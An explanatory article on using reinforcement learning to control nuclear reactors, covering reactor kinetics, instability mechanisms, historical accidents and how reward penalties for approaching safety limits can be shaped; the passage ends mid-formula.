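# Reinforcement learning control of nuclear reactors: safety risks and penalties for unstable states

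## What does a reactor controller do, and what changes when it is learned?

A nuclear reactor makes heat by splitting heavy atoms, and its controller keeps that heat at the level the plant needs. In plants running today, the controller generally follows a rule that engineers wrote and tuned. In reinforcement learning, a computer program finds the rule instead by trying actions, receiving a numerical score for what happens next, and gradually shifting towards actions that score well. Researchers have applied the method to reactor power control mostly in simulators and, in July 2026, in an experiment on a small research reactor. A difficult safety question is how fully the score reflects what an engineer means by "keep the reactor out of dangerous states".

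### How a reactor changes power

When a neutron strikes a uranium-235 nucleus, the nucleus can split (fission), releasing heat and usually two or three new neutrons. Some of these neutrons leak out of the core, some are absorbed by water, steel or other materials, and some split more nuclei. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of neutrons from one fission that cause another. When k is exactly 1, the chain reaction continues at constant power.

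Engineers call that state critical. Here the word means normal steady operation, not danger as in ordinary speech, and the European Nuclear Society likewise defines it as the normal operating condition. A reactor running steadily is critical whether it is at full power or half power.

Reactivity measures how far the reactor is from that balance:

ρ = (k − 1) / k

Reactivity is zero at steady power, positive when power tends to rise and negative when power tends to fall. Its values are small, so engineers measure it in pcm, or hundred-thousandths; a multiplication factor of 1.001 corresponds to a reactivity of about 100 pcm. Reactivity determines whether power rises or falls, but doesn't set the power level. To go from 100% power to 80%, a controller makes reactivity slightly negative for a while, then brings it back to zero at the new level.

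Most new neutrons appear at the instant of fission, but a small fraction, beta, comes out later, as certain fission products decay. The lecture slides *Reactor Kinetics* sort the nuclei responsible into six groups, with half-lives from 0.2 seconds to a minute, and describe delayed neutrons as essential to control. One generation of neutrons can follow another within a few thousandths of a second, much too fast for any motor. Delayed neutrons slow the reactor's response enough for machinery to control it, but only while reactivity stays below beta. At reactivity equal to beta the reactor is prompt critical, meaning that the chain reaction sustains itself without the delayed neutrons, and the reactor then responds too fast for machinery to control.

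Controllers change reactivity mainly by moving materials that absorb neutrons. Most large reactors use control rods, which slide into and out of the core. Some small designs use rotating drums instead, such as the Holos-Quad, a 22-megawatt (thermal) gas-cooled microreactor from HolosGen that is small enough to fit in a shipping container. Eight drums surround its core, each with a layer of boron carbide, a strong neutron absorber, on one side. The reactor's power falls when the drums turn this layer toward the core and rises when they turn it away.

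Tunkle, Abdulraheem and colleagues (2025), in *Nuclear Microreactor Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, simulated this reactor, and their numbers give a sense of scale. They approximate the reactivity that the drums add at angle θ as

ρ(θ) = (511 pcm / 2) × (1 − cos θ)

with 0° fully inward and 180° fully outward. Because of the cosine, a drum near either end of its travel does almost nothing, while one near 90° has its greatest effect, about 4.5 pcm per degree if 511 pcm is the figure for all the drums turning together. Beta in this reactor is 480 pcm, a little less than the full swing. How fast the drums turn therefore matters as much as how far. Tunkle and colleagues cap the speed at 0.5 degrees per second, partly because quick insertions of reactivity can be a hazard, and at that speed a half-turn takes six minutes.

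### One power reduction, two systems

A nuclear power plant has two separate systems that act on the chain reaction. The control system keeps power and temperatures at their targets during normal operation, and the protection system shuts the reactor down when a measured value reaches a set limit.

In a pressurised water reactor, water under high pressure carries heat from the core to make steam. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which trains its staff on such plants, describes how automatic rod control works in its *Westinghouse Technology Systems Manual*. When electricity demand falls in the evening, the turbine takes less steam. The core still makes as much heat as before, so the water warms up. The control system uses a steam pressure at the turbine as a measure of load and calculates what the coolant temperature should be. The water is now hotter than this reference, so the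 control system moves the rods in, faster if the gap is large. Reactivity goes slightly negative and power falls. The warmer water also lowers reactivity by itself, an example of reactivity feedback. As the temperature gap closes, the rods stop, and the reactor is critical again at a lower power.

The protection system also takes readings throughout. Detectors outside the core measure power by counting the neutrons that leak out, and they send signals to both the control and protection systems, according to another chapter of the NRC's *Westinghouse Technology Systems Manual*. In an ordinary power reduction, no reading reaches a limit, so the protection system does nothing.

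Suppose a fault makes the rods move out instead of in. Power and temperature climb until one of them reaches its limit, and the protection system trips the reactor. The trip signal opens one or both of two breakers in series, cutting the current to the magnets that hold the rods, and every rod falls into the core under gravity. That includes the shutdown rods, which are kept fully withdrawn in normal operation for this purpose. The control system can't stop the rods from falling, because the rod drives have no power.

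Engineers set the trip limits well below the point where damage occurs. According to an NRC review, one set of Westinghouse temperature and power trips is meant to ensure, with at least 95% probability at 95% confidence, that cooling does not break down at the surface of the most exposed fuel rod. A similar criterion applies to melting of the fuel.

A learned power controller takes over the control system's job but leaves the protection system in place, which is a large part of why people consider the idea. The controller must do more than match the target power, because it could hold power on target and still violate the plant's rod insertion limits. These limits restrict how deep the control rods may sit during operation, so that enough absorber remains outside the core for a shutdown.

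### Controllers that engineers already understand

The standard controller is the PID controller, for proportional, integral and derivative. It starts from the error e, the target minus the measurement, and computes an action u:

u = Kp × e + Ki × (accumulated sum of e) + Kd × (rate of change of e)

The first term responds to the current error, the second to the accumulated error, and the third to how fast the error is changing. For the Holos-Quad, Tunkle and colleagues searched for the constant gains Kp, Ki and Kd that gave the smallest total error on the 200-second power pattern also used to train the learned policy. They arrived at 0.078, 0 and 0.3. If power stays one percentage point above target, the drums turn inward at 0.078 degrees per second, or one degree every 13 seconds. Ki can be zero because the controller sets the drums' speed, so the drums keep turning for as long as an error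 remains and their angle already reflects the accumulated error.

A PID controller has the advantage of being simple enough for an outsider to work through in a paragraph. An engineer can calculate how close a PID loop is to oscillating, and Tunkle and colleagues attribute the dominance of traditional methods to their well-understood stability and wide industrial use. But a PID controller usually handles only one variable in one subsystem, and its overshoot and response speed are often unsatisfactory in a plant with many interacting parts, according to *Possibilities of reinforcement learning for nuclear power plants* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2024).

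Model predictive control (MPC) uses a mathematical model of the plant to predict the results of various sequences of actions. It picks the sequence that minimises an objective function while respecting the limits, applies the beginning of that sequence, and then starts over with fresh measurements. *Accelerating Nonlinear MPC by Behavior Cloning with Separated Timescales* (Beja-Battais, Grossetête and Vayatis, 2026), from Université Paris-Saclay and the French reactor builder Framatome, describes an MPC controller for load following, which means changing reactor power to match electricity demand. The controller decides when to add boron, a neutron absorber, to the coolant and when to dilute it. It looks 30 minutes ahead in one-minute steps. At every step, it requires the balance of power between the top and bottom halves of the core to stay within 5 percentage points of a reference. This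 requirement is a constraint, a limit separate from the objective function.

*Structured Representation Learning for Behavior Cloning* (Beja-Battais, Grossetête and Vayatis, 2026) compared a predictive controller with neural networks trained to copy it, over 1,000 simulated 48-hour periods. The predictive controller kept to the limit in every period. The networks did so in only 92% to 98% of periods, although their commands differed from the controller's by less than 1% on average. Because the networks learned by imitation, the result doesn't establish how safe reinforcement learning is, but it does show that a network can closely resemble a safe controller without being safe itself. The predictive controller's perfect score also comes from a simulator, and it could do worse in a real plant if its model of that plant is inaccurate.

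### What reinforcement learning does differently

Reinforcement learning needs neither hand-set gains nor an optimisation at every step. It needs something to practise on and a score. Gong and colleagues give the standard vocabulary. At each step the program receives an observation, here a set of measurements. A policy, usually a neural network, turns the observation into an action. The environment changes in response and returns a reward, a single number. A run of such steps from start to finish is an episode. Training adjusts the network so that the policy collects more reward over time, not just at the next step:

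return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, sets how much later rewards count. With one-second steps and a γ of 0.99, a common choice, a reward counts for about 37% of its full value if it is 100 seconds away, about 5% if it is five minutes away, and practically nothing if it is an hour away. But xenon-135, a fission product that absorbs neutrons, shifts reactivity over hours after a power change, so training with this discount factor gives a policy almost no reward for preparing for that shift.

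In the Holos-Quad simulations of Tunkle and colleagues, in the version where all eight drums turn together, a neural network sets the drum speed each second, between −0.5 and +0.5 degrees per second. Its inputs are the current power, the power one second earlier, the target power for the next second and the drum angle. The angle is included because the same turn has a different effect at different angles, and the earlier power because the network has no memory.

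In an invented example, power is 80.0%, down from 80.4% a second ago, the target is 79.5%, and the drums are at 85 degrees. The policy outputs −0.2, so the drums turn 0.2 degrees inward. The simulator solves its equations for neutrons, temperatures and xenon over the next second and returns a new power of 79.6%. The reward is 2 minus the distance from the target in percentage points, or 1.9, and the cycle repeats for the next second.

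During training, the speed is partly random, so similar situations lead to slightly different actions. The learning algorithm periodically uses the collected rewards to adjust the network, making the actions that worked out well more likely. The network begins with random weights, so the first episodes go badly. They usually end early because, during training, the simulation stops once power is more than 5 points off target or the drums reach the end of their travel. Tunkle and colleagues ran 2 million one-second steps, about 23 days of reactor time, on a single 200-second pattern that ramps from 100% power down to 55% and back up to 80%. They tested the best network, which had appeared after about 1.2 million steps.

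Several algorithms can do the adjusting, and three names recur in work on reactors:

- Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Tunkle and colleagues used, limits how far the policy can change in one update, and this keeps learning stable.
- Soft actor-critic (SAC) rewards the policy for keeping some randomness in its actions as well as for scoring well; an earlier team used it to run four valves and a heater while a simulated pressurised water reactor warmed up.
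- Deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) trains a policy that gives one definite action for each observation, using a second network that estimates how good the action is; researchers have applied it to the rods of a simulated boiling water reactor.

None of the three changes what the score measures. If the reward leaves something out, a better algorithm will not put it back.

### Why researchers want a learned controller

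Load following is the most immediate reason. Beja-Battais and colleagues note that most nuclear plants are built to run steadily at high power (base load), while grids increasingly need them to vary their output. Each change in power disturbs the reactor's temperatures and xenon levels, and an operator or a controller has to compensate.

The argument for automating microreactors is mostly about the cost and availability of operators. A small reactor earns little, so a full crew is a relatively large expense, and some of the intended sites are remote settlements or disaster areas where a crew is hard to find. *Reinforcement learning for nuclear microreactor control*, the University of Michigan's account of the Holos-Quad work, also mentions spacecraft, where a reactor would have to run completely on its own. Regulators may also be moving toward autonomous operation. *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky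 and colleagues, 2026) reports that a microreactor rule the NRC proposed in 2026 anticipates it, but this is a second-hand account written for a company that sells automation.

Another motive for using a learned controller is to command several actuators separately. In the Holos-Quad study, the PID controller could only send a single speed to all eight drums. A learned policy can send each drum a different speed, which might help if a drum jams or one side of the core runs hotter. This is in principle the most interesting motive, but Tunkle and colleagues could test only part of it. They set up runs with randomly disabled drums, in which the remaining drums had to move further to compensate. But as they acknowledge, their reactor model treats the whole core as a single point, so it can't represent one side running hotter than the other.

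Advocates also argue that learned controllers respond faster. Majdi Radaideh, the senior author of the Holos-Quad study, told the university that predictive control often struggles in real time because it has to keep repeating its optimisation, whereas a trained network responds almost at once. The Framatome figures support him only in part. A single optimisation could take up to a minute, which would be too slow for drums that need a new command every second. But a whole 48-hour run took less than six minutes of computing, so the typical optimisation must be quick, and a minute's wait matters much less when each boron command lasts ten minutes. Predictive control might well be fast enough for a microreactor too, if the model is as simple as the one Tunkle and colleagues used, but they compared their policies with PID and not with predictive control, so their study doesn't show whether it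 would be.

Much of the field has the same gap. Neural-network control of reactors goes back at least to the 1990s, according to *Agentic Physical AI toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems* (2025), and several recent reinforcement learning studies report better tracking than PID controllers with fixed gains. But a fixed-gain controller is a fairly weak baseline for a reactor whose response changes with power level and drum angle. A PID controller whose gains change with power would be a fairer baseline, and a predictive controller would be harder to beat.

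### Why trial and error has to stay off the plant

Reinforcement learning already runs equipment in other industries. Tunkle and colleagues cite commercial cooling systems, where it cut energy use by 9% to 13%, and four coal-fired power stations, where it improved combustion. A poor choice by a cooling policy leaves a building warm and wastes electricity. A reactor core, however, holds a large stock of radioactive fission products behind barriers that depend on the fuel staying cool, and the worst outcomes cannot be undone by resetting the system.

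The protection system makes those outcomes unlikely even when the controller is bad. In most cases, a poor drum command would end in a trip, which shuts the reactor down safely. Still, a controller that regularly drives the plant to its trip limits relies routinely on a defence that engineers meant for rare faults. The two systems can also share detectors, so a false reading may mislead the controller just when the protection system's measurements are least reliable. Plants use several separate measuring channels to guard against this.

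Learning on the plant itself would make such demands routine. The Holos-Quad policy began with random weights and improved through repeated failure over the equivalent of weeks of operation. In a simulator, a failed episode takes a fraction of a second of computing. On a real reactor, each failure would be a power excursion, and no operator or regulator would accept thousands of them to tune a controller. The learning therefore happens in a simulator, often a much simplified one, and the policy reaches the plant with whatever it learned from the simulator and the reward. According to the university's account, the technique needs extensive validation under more realistic conditions before use on a real reactor.

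## When does a reactor become unstable, and how much time is there to react?

The Holos-Quad policy learned in a simulator that consists of a short set of equations for total power, three temperatures and two fission products. The power equations are called point kinetics because they treat the core as a single point, with power rising and falling everywhere together. The same equations show how long a controller has to correct a mistake, which can range from a few thousandths of a second to several hours, depending on the reactor and the fault.

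### The point kinetics equations

Tunkle and colleagues write power, n, as a fraction of its starting value, so that steady full power is n = 1:

dn/dt = ((ρ − β) / Λ) × n + Σ (βᵢ / Λ) × cᵢ

dcᵢ/dt = λᵢ × (n − cᵢ)

Λ is the generation time, roughly the average time from the birth of one neutron to the birth of the neutrons that replace it. In the Holos-Quad model it is 0.00168 seconds. cᵢ is the amount of fission products in group i that will later emit delayed neutrons, relative to its starting value. Each of the six groups has its own share βᵢ of the delayed fraction and its own decay rate λᵢ, and Σ sums over the groups.

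The first term of the top equation describes the prompt neutrons. Because a fraction β of the new neutrons arrives late, the prompt neutrons alone cannot sustain the reaction while ρ is below β, and power would die away without the delayed neutrons. The second term describes the delayed neutrons now arriving from earlier fissions. At steady power the two terms cancel.

In the lower equation, each stock moves towards the current power at its own pace. The slowest group in the Holos-Quad takes more than a minute to respond, and the fastest takes about a quarter of a second. The supply of most delayed neutrons therefore reflects the power some seconds earlier.

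### The prompt jump

Suppose reactivity suddenly steps from zero to ρ. The stocks have had no time to change, so every cᵢ is still 1 and the second term is still β/Λ. Power rises until the two terms balance again:

(ρ − β) × n + β = 0, so n = β / (β − ρ)

A sudden increase in reactivity causes a rapid rise in power called the prompt jump. The delayed neutron fraction, beta, is 480.1 pcm in the Holos-Quad, so a step of 100 pcm raises power to 480.1/380.1, or 1.26 times its starting value, and a step of 240 pcm doubles it. Kochunas (2024), in a review of a project on semi-autonomous gas-cooled reactors, uses a load-following ramp of 20% of rated power per minute. A 100 pcm step produces a larger change in about one second than this ramp does in a minute.

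After the jump, the stocks begin to catch up with the higher power, the supply of delayed neutrons grows, and power keeps climbing. If nothing else changes, it settles into exponential growth at a rate ω, which the point kinetics equations fix through

ρ = Λω + Σ βᵢω / (ω + λᵢ)

The time 1/ω is the e-folding time, in which power multiplies by about 2.7. The Holos-Quad parameters give these values when temperature feedback is left out:

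| Step in reactivity | Power after the prompt jump | E-folding time afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 18 pcm | 1.04 times | about 280 s |
| 100 pcm | 1.26 times | 31 s |
| 240 pcm | 2 times | 6 s |
| 480 pcm (prompt critical) | formula fails | 1.3 s |
| 580 pcm | formula fails | 0.8 s |

The prompt jump formula is an approximation that fails as ρ approaches β, where it divides by zero. At 450 pcm it predicts a sixteen-fold jump, but the jump would have a time constant, Λ/(β − ρ), of more than five seconds, and the delayed neutrons would change a great deal in that time. Even at 100 pcm the formula is only fairly accurate for this reactor. The time constant is 0.44 seconds, long enough for the fastest delayed groups to respond, so power passes the predicted 26% rise after about a second without levelling off.

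The formula works better in reactors with shorter generation times. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Control of a Boiling Water Reactor* (Chen and Ray, 2022) uses a model with a generation time of 40 microseconds and a beta of 560 pcm. Its parameters come from a stability test at the Vermont Yankee plant. In this model, a 100 pcm reactivity step raises power by 22%, with a time constant under a hundredth of a second.

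Downward steps in reactivity follow the same formula. A trip that takes reactivity to minus ten times beta cuts fission power to one-eleventh of its initial value almost at once. The remaining fission power then falls slowly because the longest-lived group of delayed-neutron precursors keeps supplying neutrons, with a time constant of about 80 seconds.

### Beyond prompt critical

When ρ exceeds β, prompt neutrons alone can sustain a growing chain reaction, and a common estimate of the e-folding time is Λ/(ρ − β). For the Holos-Quad at 100 pcm above prompt critical, this gives 1.7 seconds. The table's figure is half that because the estimate ignores delayed neutrons, which still contribute substantially in a reactor with such a long generation time. The table also shows that the time available shrinks smoothly as reactivity rises past β (480 pcm), and that it is already down to six seconds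 at half of β.

Power can rise much faster in a water-cooled reactor. With Chen and Ray's generation time of 40 microseconds, the e-folding time at 100 pcm above prompt critical is 0.04 seconds, and a generation time of 20 microseconds would halve it to 0.02 seconds. A controller that acts once a second, as the Holos-Quad policy does, would be too slow to help. Even at the slower rate, power would multiply by 2.7 about 25 times between actions, unless heat or steam stopped the reaction first.

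For the same excess reactivity, the microreactor's design allows about twenty times as long to react as the boiling water reactor's. But that is still only 0.8 seconds, which is too short for a motor that turns the control drums at half a degree per second.

### How fast can the drums add reactivity?

A policy can only turn the drums, and their speed is capped, so it can't command a sudden step in reactivity. The hazard depends on how much reactivity the drums add per second at top speed. The maximum is 2.2 pcm per second if the 511 pcm in the drum formula covers all eight drums together, or 18 pcm per second if each drum is worth 511 pcm.

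Tunkle and colleagues say the formula applies "for each drum", though the same sentence refers to the total from the drums. Their results support the per-drum reading. On 200-second runs, they report a control effort (the total angle turned over a run) of 228 to 246 degrees for the policy that commands eight drums separately. One drum can turn at most 100 degrees in that time, so the figure must be a sum over drums. The PID controller's 94 degrees, on a pattern that falls from full power to 30%, is then about 12 degrees per drum.

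Only a per-drum reading of the 511 pcm figure fits the paper's other numbers, although this is an inference and the paper doesn't state it outright. When power falls, the core cools and reactivity rises, and the drums have to cancel that rise. Even if power averaged only 20 percentage points below full over the 200 seconds, the paper's heat capacities and temperature coefficients imply that the core would be about 30 degrees cooler and the drums would have to cancel roughly 190 pcm. Turning the drums twelve degrees provides at most about 50 pcm if 511 pcm is the total, or about 420 pcm if it is per drum. The eight drums together therefore span about 4,090 pcm, more than eight times beta.

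At the full speed of 18 pcm per second, a one-second action can raise power by about 4%. If a faulty policy kept turning all the drums outward from full power, power would pass 110% in a little over two seconds. Tunkle and colleagues end any simulated run that reaches that level. Reactivity would take 27 seconds to reach beta if nothing counteracted the increase.

Temperature feedback would oppose the added reactivity. Each degree of warming in the fuel and graphite removes about 6.6 pcm, so cancelling 18 pcm per second takes 2.7 degrees of warming per second. Heating a core of this mass that quickly requires nearly 60 megawatts more than the coolant carries away, and the reactor is rated at 22 megawatts. Feedback would therefore probably keep the reactor below prompt critical, but at several times its rated power. With the speed cap, the likely result of a bad policy is overpower rather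 than prompt criticality, and the protection system would have a couple of seconds to act.

Tunkle and colleagues did not simulate accidents beyond prompt critical because, they say, a separate set of emergency rods exists for them. They say 0.5 degrees per second is enough for load following and the industry's limit is 1 degree per second. The higher speed would double all of these rates.

Drum worth is uncertain. In *Error Analysis of a Hybrid Control Drum Worth Model*, Price, Kinast and Kochunas found that errors in predicted criticality could average 70 pcm in the most complex version of their model and 215 pcm in the simplest. A controller that measures power will correct for a constant error, so such an error is less worrying than a sudden step of the same size. An error in the slope of the worth curve matters more, because it changes how strongly the reactor responds to every command.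 Majdi Radaideh told the University of Michigan that the team's next steps are calibration and high-fidelity simulation.

Point kinetics also leaves out differences between parts of the core. When the policy with eight separate commands turned some drums inward and others outward, their effects cancelled in the equations and power stayed on target. Tunkle and colleagues point out that the power distribution in a real core would have become badly uneven. Fuel next to an outward-turned drum could overheat while total power looked normal.

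### Feedback that helps, and feedback that arrives late

Negative feedback is the main reason a reactor can tolerate small mistakes. After a 100 pcm step in the Holos-Quad, about 15 degrees of warming brings reactivity back to zero, which takes some tens of seconds at the higher power. Power rises well past 26% above its starting level before it falls again. The model's heat-transfer constants imply that it settles only about 4% above that level, so an engineer who checked only the final state would miss the dangerous peak.

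If feedback were positive, so that each degree of warming added 6.6 pcm instead of removing it, the same 15 degrees of warming would turn a 100 pcm disturbance into 200 pcm, and the reactor would heat faster. A controller can in principle hold such a reactor steady, but it must always respond quickly, and any interruption lets power run away. Designers therefore try to make the overall feedback negative throughout the operating range.

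Negative feedback can also make a reactor unstable if it acts too late. In a boiling water reactor, the cooling water boils inside the core, and the steam bubbles, or voids, reduce reactivity because steam slows neutrons much less effectively than water. When power rises, this effect is delayed while the fuel heats up, the water boils, and the bubbles travel up the channel. By the time reactivity falls, power may already be falling, and the late correction pushes it down further. The voids then shrink, reactivity rises again after a similar delay, and power swings back up.

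Chen and Ray reproduce this with one equation for the void reactivity ρα, driven by the excess fuel temperature T:

d²ρα/dt² + 2.25 × dρα/dt + 6.82 × ρα = ξ × T

The left side is the equation of a damped spring with a natural period of about 2.4 seconds. The coefficient ξ is negative and sets how strongly hot fuel drives the voids. Chen and Ray varied ξ relative to its critical value, running the model without a controller for 1,000 seconds at each of 1,400 settings. They recorded the peaks and troughs of power in the second half of each run. Up to the critical value, a disturbance dies out. Between 1 and about 1.65 times that value, power settles into a repeating oscillation, called a limit cycle, that never dies out. Above about 1.65 times, the swings become irregular and possibly chaotic.

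Real boiling water reactors come closest to this behaviour at high power and low coolant flow. The power peak in each swing can strain the fuel even while the reactor is critical on average and far from prompt critical.

In Chen and Ray's model, the rod drive has a time constant of one second and the power detector has a time constant of 0.1 seconds. During an oscillation with a period of 2.4 seconds, these lags together delay the rods by nearly a quarter of a cycle. A controller that responds only to the current power reading would often move the rods at the wrong time. It has to anticipate the oscillation, and a policy trained on a simulator with faster rods could make the oscillation worse.

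### Xenon and the slow loss of reserve

Xenon-135 disturbs a reactor over hours. In the Holos-Quad model, a hundred fissions produce only about 0.2 xenon-135 nuclei directly. Most xenon-135 comes from iodine-135, which fission produces at 6.1 nuclei per hundred fissions and which has a half-life of 6.7 hours. Xenon-135 then either decays, with a half-life of 9.2 hours, or absorbs a neutron and becomes a harmless isotope.

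When a controller cuts power, neutrons immediately burn off less xenon, but the iodine made at the old power keeps decaying into xenon. Xenon therefore builds up for several hours and lowers reactivity, so the controller must withdraw absorber to hold the new power. Later the xenon decays, and the controller must reinsert absorber. When power increases, the extra neutrons at first burn off more xenon, which adds reactivity and tends to raise power further, so xenon acts as a positive feedback over a span of hours.

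Even a slow drum motor can keep up with changes in xenon, but the controller also has to plan ahead. In a 20,000-second test, the learned policy of Tunkle and colleagues, which was trained on patterns only 200 seconds long, partly offset the xenon but let a tracking error build up. Withdrawing rods or drums to make up for xenon also leaves fewer to withdraw for other purposes, and the reactor ends up at normal power in an unusual configuration.

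In a large core, xenon can also build up in one half while it burns off in the other. Power then drifts between the top and bottom over roughly a day, while total power stays constant. Framatome's limit on the power balance between the two halves guards against this. Point kinetics does not model how power is distributed within the core, so a policy trained on it does not learn to damp this drift.

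### Overheating with the chain reaction under control

Fuel can overheat even when reactivity is zero or strongly negative, if the coolant removes heat more slowly than the fuel releases it. In a pressurised water reactor, the usual measure of this risk is the departure from nucleate boiling ratio (DNBR), the heat flux at which cooling of the fuel would fail divided by the actual heat flux. At a ratio of 1, a film of steam covers the fuel's outer metal tube and slows the transfer of heat to the water, so the tube heats up within seconds.

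If the ratio is 1.5 and power jumps by 26%, the ratio falls to about 1.2 once the heat reaches the surface. The fuel delays this a little. In Chen and Ray's boiling water model, fuel temperature follows power with a time constant of about four seconds, so a very brief spike does less harm than a long, lower one. The ratio also falls if a pump slows down or pressure drops, even if power stays constant, and a controller that monitors only power would not detect this. The Holos-Quad is cooled by helium, which doesn't boil, so its corresponding limits are on temperature.

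A reactor still needs cooling after a trip because the fission products in its fuel continue to decay and release heat. Neither rods nor drums can stop this decay. By a standard approximation, a reactor that has run for a year still produces about 6% of its former power one second after shutdown, 1% after an hour and 0.5% after a day. For the Holos-Quad, these are roughly 1.4 megawatts, 240 kilowatts and 100 kilowatts.

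How urgently decay heat must be removed depends on how much material can absorb it. The Holos-Quad model has 11.6 tonnes of moderator and 2 tonnes of fuel. If all cooling stopped at the moment of shutdown, decay heat would warm them by only about 50 degrees in the first hour. A large water-cooled reactor has far more power for its mass, and without cooling its fuel can be damaged within hours. Both reactors need coolant flow to remove the heat, but a policy that only turns control drums does not control that flow.

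### Two accidents

The US Army developed SL-1, a small boiling water reactor in Idaho rated at 3 megawatts of heat, to supply remote bases. On 3 January 1961, three operators were reconnecting its control rods to their drives after a maintenance shutdown. This required lifting the central rod about 10 centimetres, but investigators for the US Atomic Energy Commission concluded that someone had pulled it up about 50 centimetres, and they never established why.

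That one rod added about 2,400 pcm, several times beta, in a fraction of a second. Power then grew by a factor of 2.7 roughly every 4 milliseconds and peaked near 20,000 megawatts before steam and the destruction of the fuel ended the reaction. All three men died. No control or protection system could have moved a rod in that time. At their capped speed, the Holos-Quad drums would need more than two minutes to add as much reactivity. Limits on the worth and speed of each rod or drum therefore protect a plant against power surges too fast for any controller to stop.

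The conditions for the Chernobyl accident of 26 April 1986 developed over many hours. Operators of unit 4, a Soviet RBMK reactor with graphite blocks and boiling water channels, had reduced power to test whether a turbine could keep the pumps running as it slowed down. Power fell to about 30 megawatts of heat, much lower than they intended, and they raised it back to only 200. The planned minimum was 700, and the reactor was rated for 3,200. Xenon had been building up since the first reduction, and to compensate, the operators withdrew almost all the control rods.

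The reactor was now critical at 6% of rated power. In an RBMK, the graphite did most of the slowing of neutrons and the water mainly absorbed them, so more steam meant more reactivity. At low power, this positive effect outweighed the negative feedback from the fuel, which made the reactor unstable even though the reading on a power meter would look harmless. During the test, the pumps slowed and the water boiled more.

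The operators then pressed the emergency shutdown button. The rods needed about 18 seconds to enter the core fully. A length of graphite hung below each absorber, and as a fully withdrawn rod began to descend, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the core and added reactivity there. Within seconds, power surged far beyond the rated level and destroyed the reactor.

The International Atomic Energy Agency's safety advisory group at first blamed mainly the operators. Its revised 1992 report, INSAG-7, gave much more weight to the design of the rods and the positive steam effect. The report also found that the reserve of inserted rods had become essential to safety, yet the plant had no automatic trip tied to it and no convenient display of it in the control room. Operators could bring the reactor close to instability over several hours while power, the quantity they were controlling,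 stayed low. A learned controller whose score depends only on power could do the same.

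## How are dangerous states penalised, and how fast should the penalty grow?

A score that depends only on power leaves a policy free to drift towards every other limit of the plant. The usual remedy is a penalty, a negative term in the reward for an unwanted state or action. In its simplest form, the reward at each step becomes

reward = task score − w × φ(x)

Here x is the fraction of the way from a safe reference state, which the designer picks, to a limit. It is 0 at the reference and 1 at the limit, so if the reference is full power and the limit is 110% power, x is 0.5 at 105%. The weight w sets how large the penalty is relative to the rest of the score, and the shape φ sets how much of the penalty applies before the reactor reaches the limit.

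### The common shapes

The bluntest method is to end the episode when the reactor reaches the limit. The formula then needs no penalty term φ, because the policy is already penalised by losing all the reward it could still have collected.

A fixed penalty subtracts the same amount C whenever the state is past the limit, so it depends on that limit being set correctly. *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (2025) uses one for a simulated polymerisation reactor (chemical, not nuclear). It subtracts 1,000 when the temperature drops below −50 °C, which the paper calls thermal runaway. Runaway normally means that the temperature climbs out of control, so this may be a misprint. If the simulator really uses that condition, an overheating reactor would never incur the penalty.

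A hinge penalty is zero up to a chosen margin and then rises in a straight line. A quadratic penalty rises slowly at first and faster later. Designers can also square only the excess over a limit. *Surpassing legacy approaches to PWR core reload optimization with single-objective Reinforcement learning* (2024) does this for a program that arranges fuel in a pressurised water reactor core. It squares the relative excess over each of seven safety-related limits and multiplies by 25,000, so the penalty is 2.5 for exceeding a limit by 1% and 250 for exceeding it by 10%. A design that meets every limit also receives a bonus of 1, and losing that bonus acts as a small fixed penalty. A penalty that starts at the limit is reasonable there, because the violations occur only in proposed designs, not in an operating reactor.

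Barrier penalties grow without bound as the state approaches the limit, and the inverse barrier grows faster than the logarithmic barrier. In the table, the weight is 1 and the hinge penalty's margin starts at x = 0.8.

| Penalty | φ(x) | x = 0.5 | x = 0.9 | x = 0.99 | At the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ending the episode | none | 0 | 0 | 0 | all later reward lost |
| Fixed charge | C if x ≥ 1, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | C |
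| Hinge | max(0, x − 0.8) | 0 | 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.2 |
| Linear | x | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 1 |
| Quadratic | x² | 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.98 | 1 |
| Logarithmic barrier | −ln(1 − x) | 0.69 | 2.3 | 4.6 | infinite |
| Inverse barrier | x / (1 − x) | 1 | 9 | 99 | infinite |

As x rises from 0.9 to 0.99, the linear penalty grows by 10%, the logarithmic barrier doubles, and the inverse barrier grows elevenfold.

Both barriers need a special rule for states past the limit, because a simulator that moves in one-second steps can jump from x = 0.95 to x = 1.01. At 1.01 the logarithm is undefined, and the inverse barrier is −101, which the reward formula would turn into a bonus of 101. *Active Disruption Avoidance and Trajectory Design for Tokamak Ramp-downs* (2024), a study of how to safely shut down the plasma in a fusion machine, models its penalty on a logarithmic barrier but clips it to keep it finite.

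### The prompt jump is an inverse barrier

Reactor physics offers one argument for steep growth. The prompt jump multiplies power by about β / (β − ρ), so the fractional rise is that number minus 1:

β / (β − ρ) − 1 = ρ / (β − ρ) = x / (1 − x), with x = ρ / β

This formula is exactly the inverse barrier, with prompt critical as the limit. In the Holos-Quad model, it predicts that a step of 432 pcm (x = 0.9) would multiply power by ten and a step of 475 pcm (x = 0.99) by a hundred. A linear penalty on reactivity would be only 10% larger for the second step, although the predicted power is ten times as high.

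The prompt jump formula fails close to β, so the infinite penalty at x = 1 is an artefact of the approximation. Penalising power error also gives much of this steepness without an inverse barrier. If each percentage point of power error adds a penalty of one unit per second, a sudden step of 240 pcm at full power adds about 100 units per second once power has doubled. The inverse barrier adds most when the designer penalises reactivity directly, which is easy in a simulator but harder in a plant, where engineers have to infer reactivity from the power signal.

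Cooling limits follow a different curve. A natural choice for x is 1 divided by the departure from nucleate boiling ratio (DNBR), and the fuel's metal tube heats up abruptly only when x reaches 1. The harm is therefore closer to a fixed amount than a growing one. An earlier penalty makes sense because nobody knows x exactly, and the true value might be 1 when the reading is 0.95. How fast a penalty should grow near a limit is a design choice, and the prompt jump is one reason to make it steep.

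The limit in this argument is ρ = β, not ρ = 0. A penalty for being near critical would push the reactor away from normal operation. Radaideh, Tunkle and colleagues (2024), in *Multistep Criticality Search and Power Shaping in Microreactors with Reinforcement Learning*, do the opposite and reward the policy for reaching it. Their program sets the drums of a simulated 4-megawatt microreactor, and its reward is

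r = 1 / (f₁ + f₂ + f₃)

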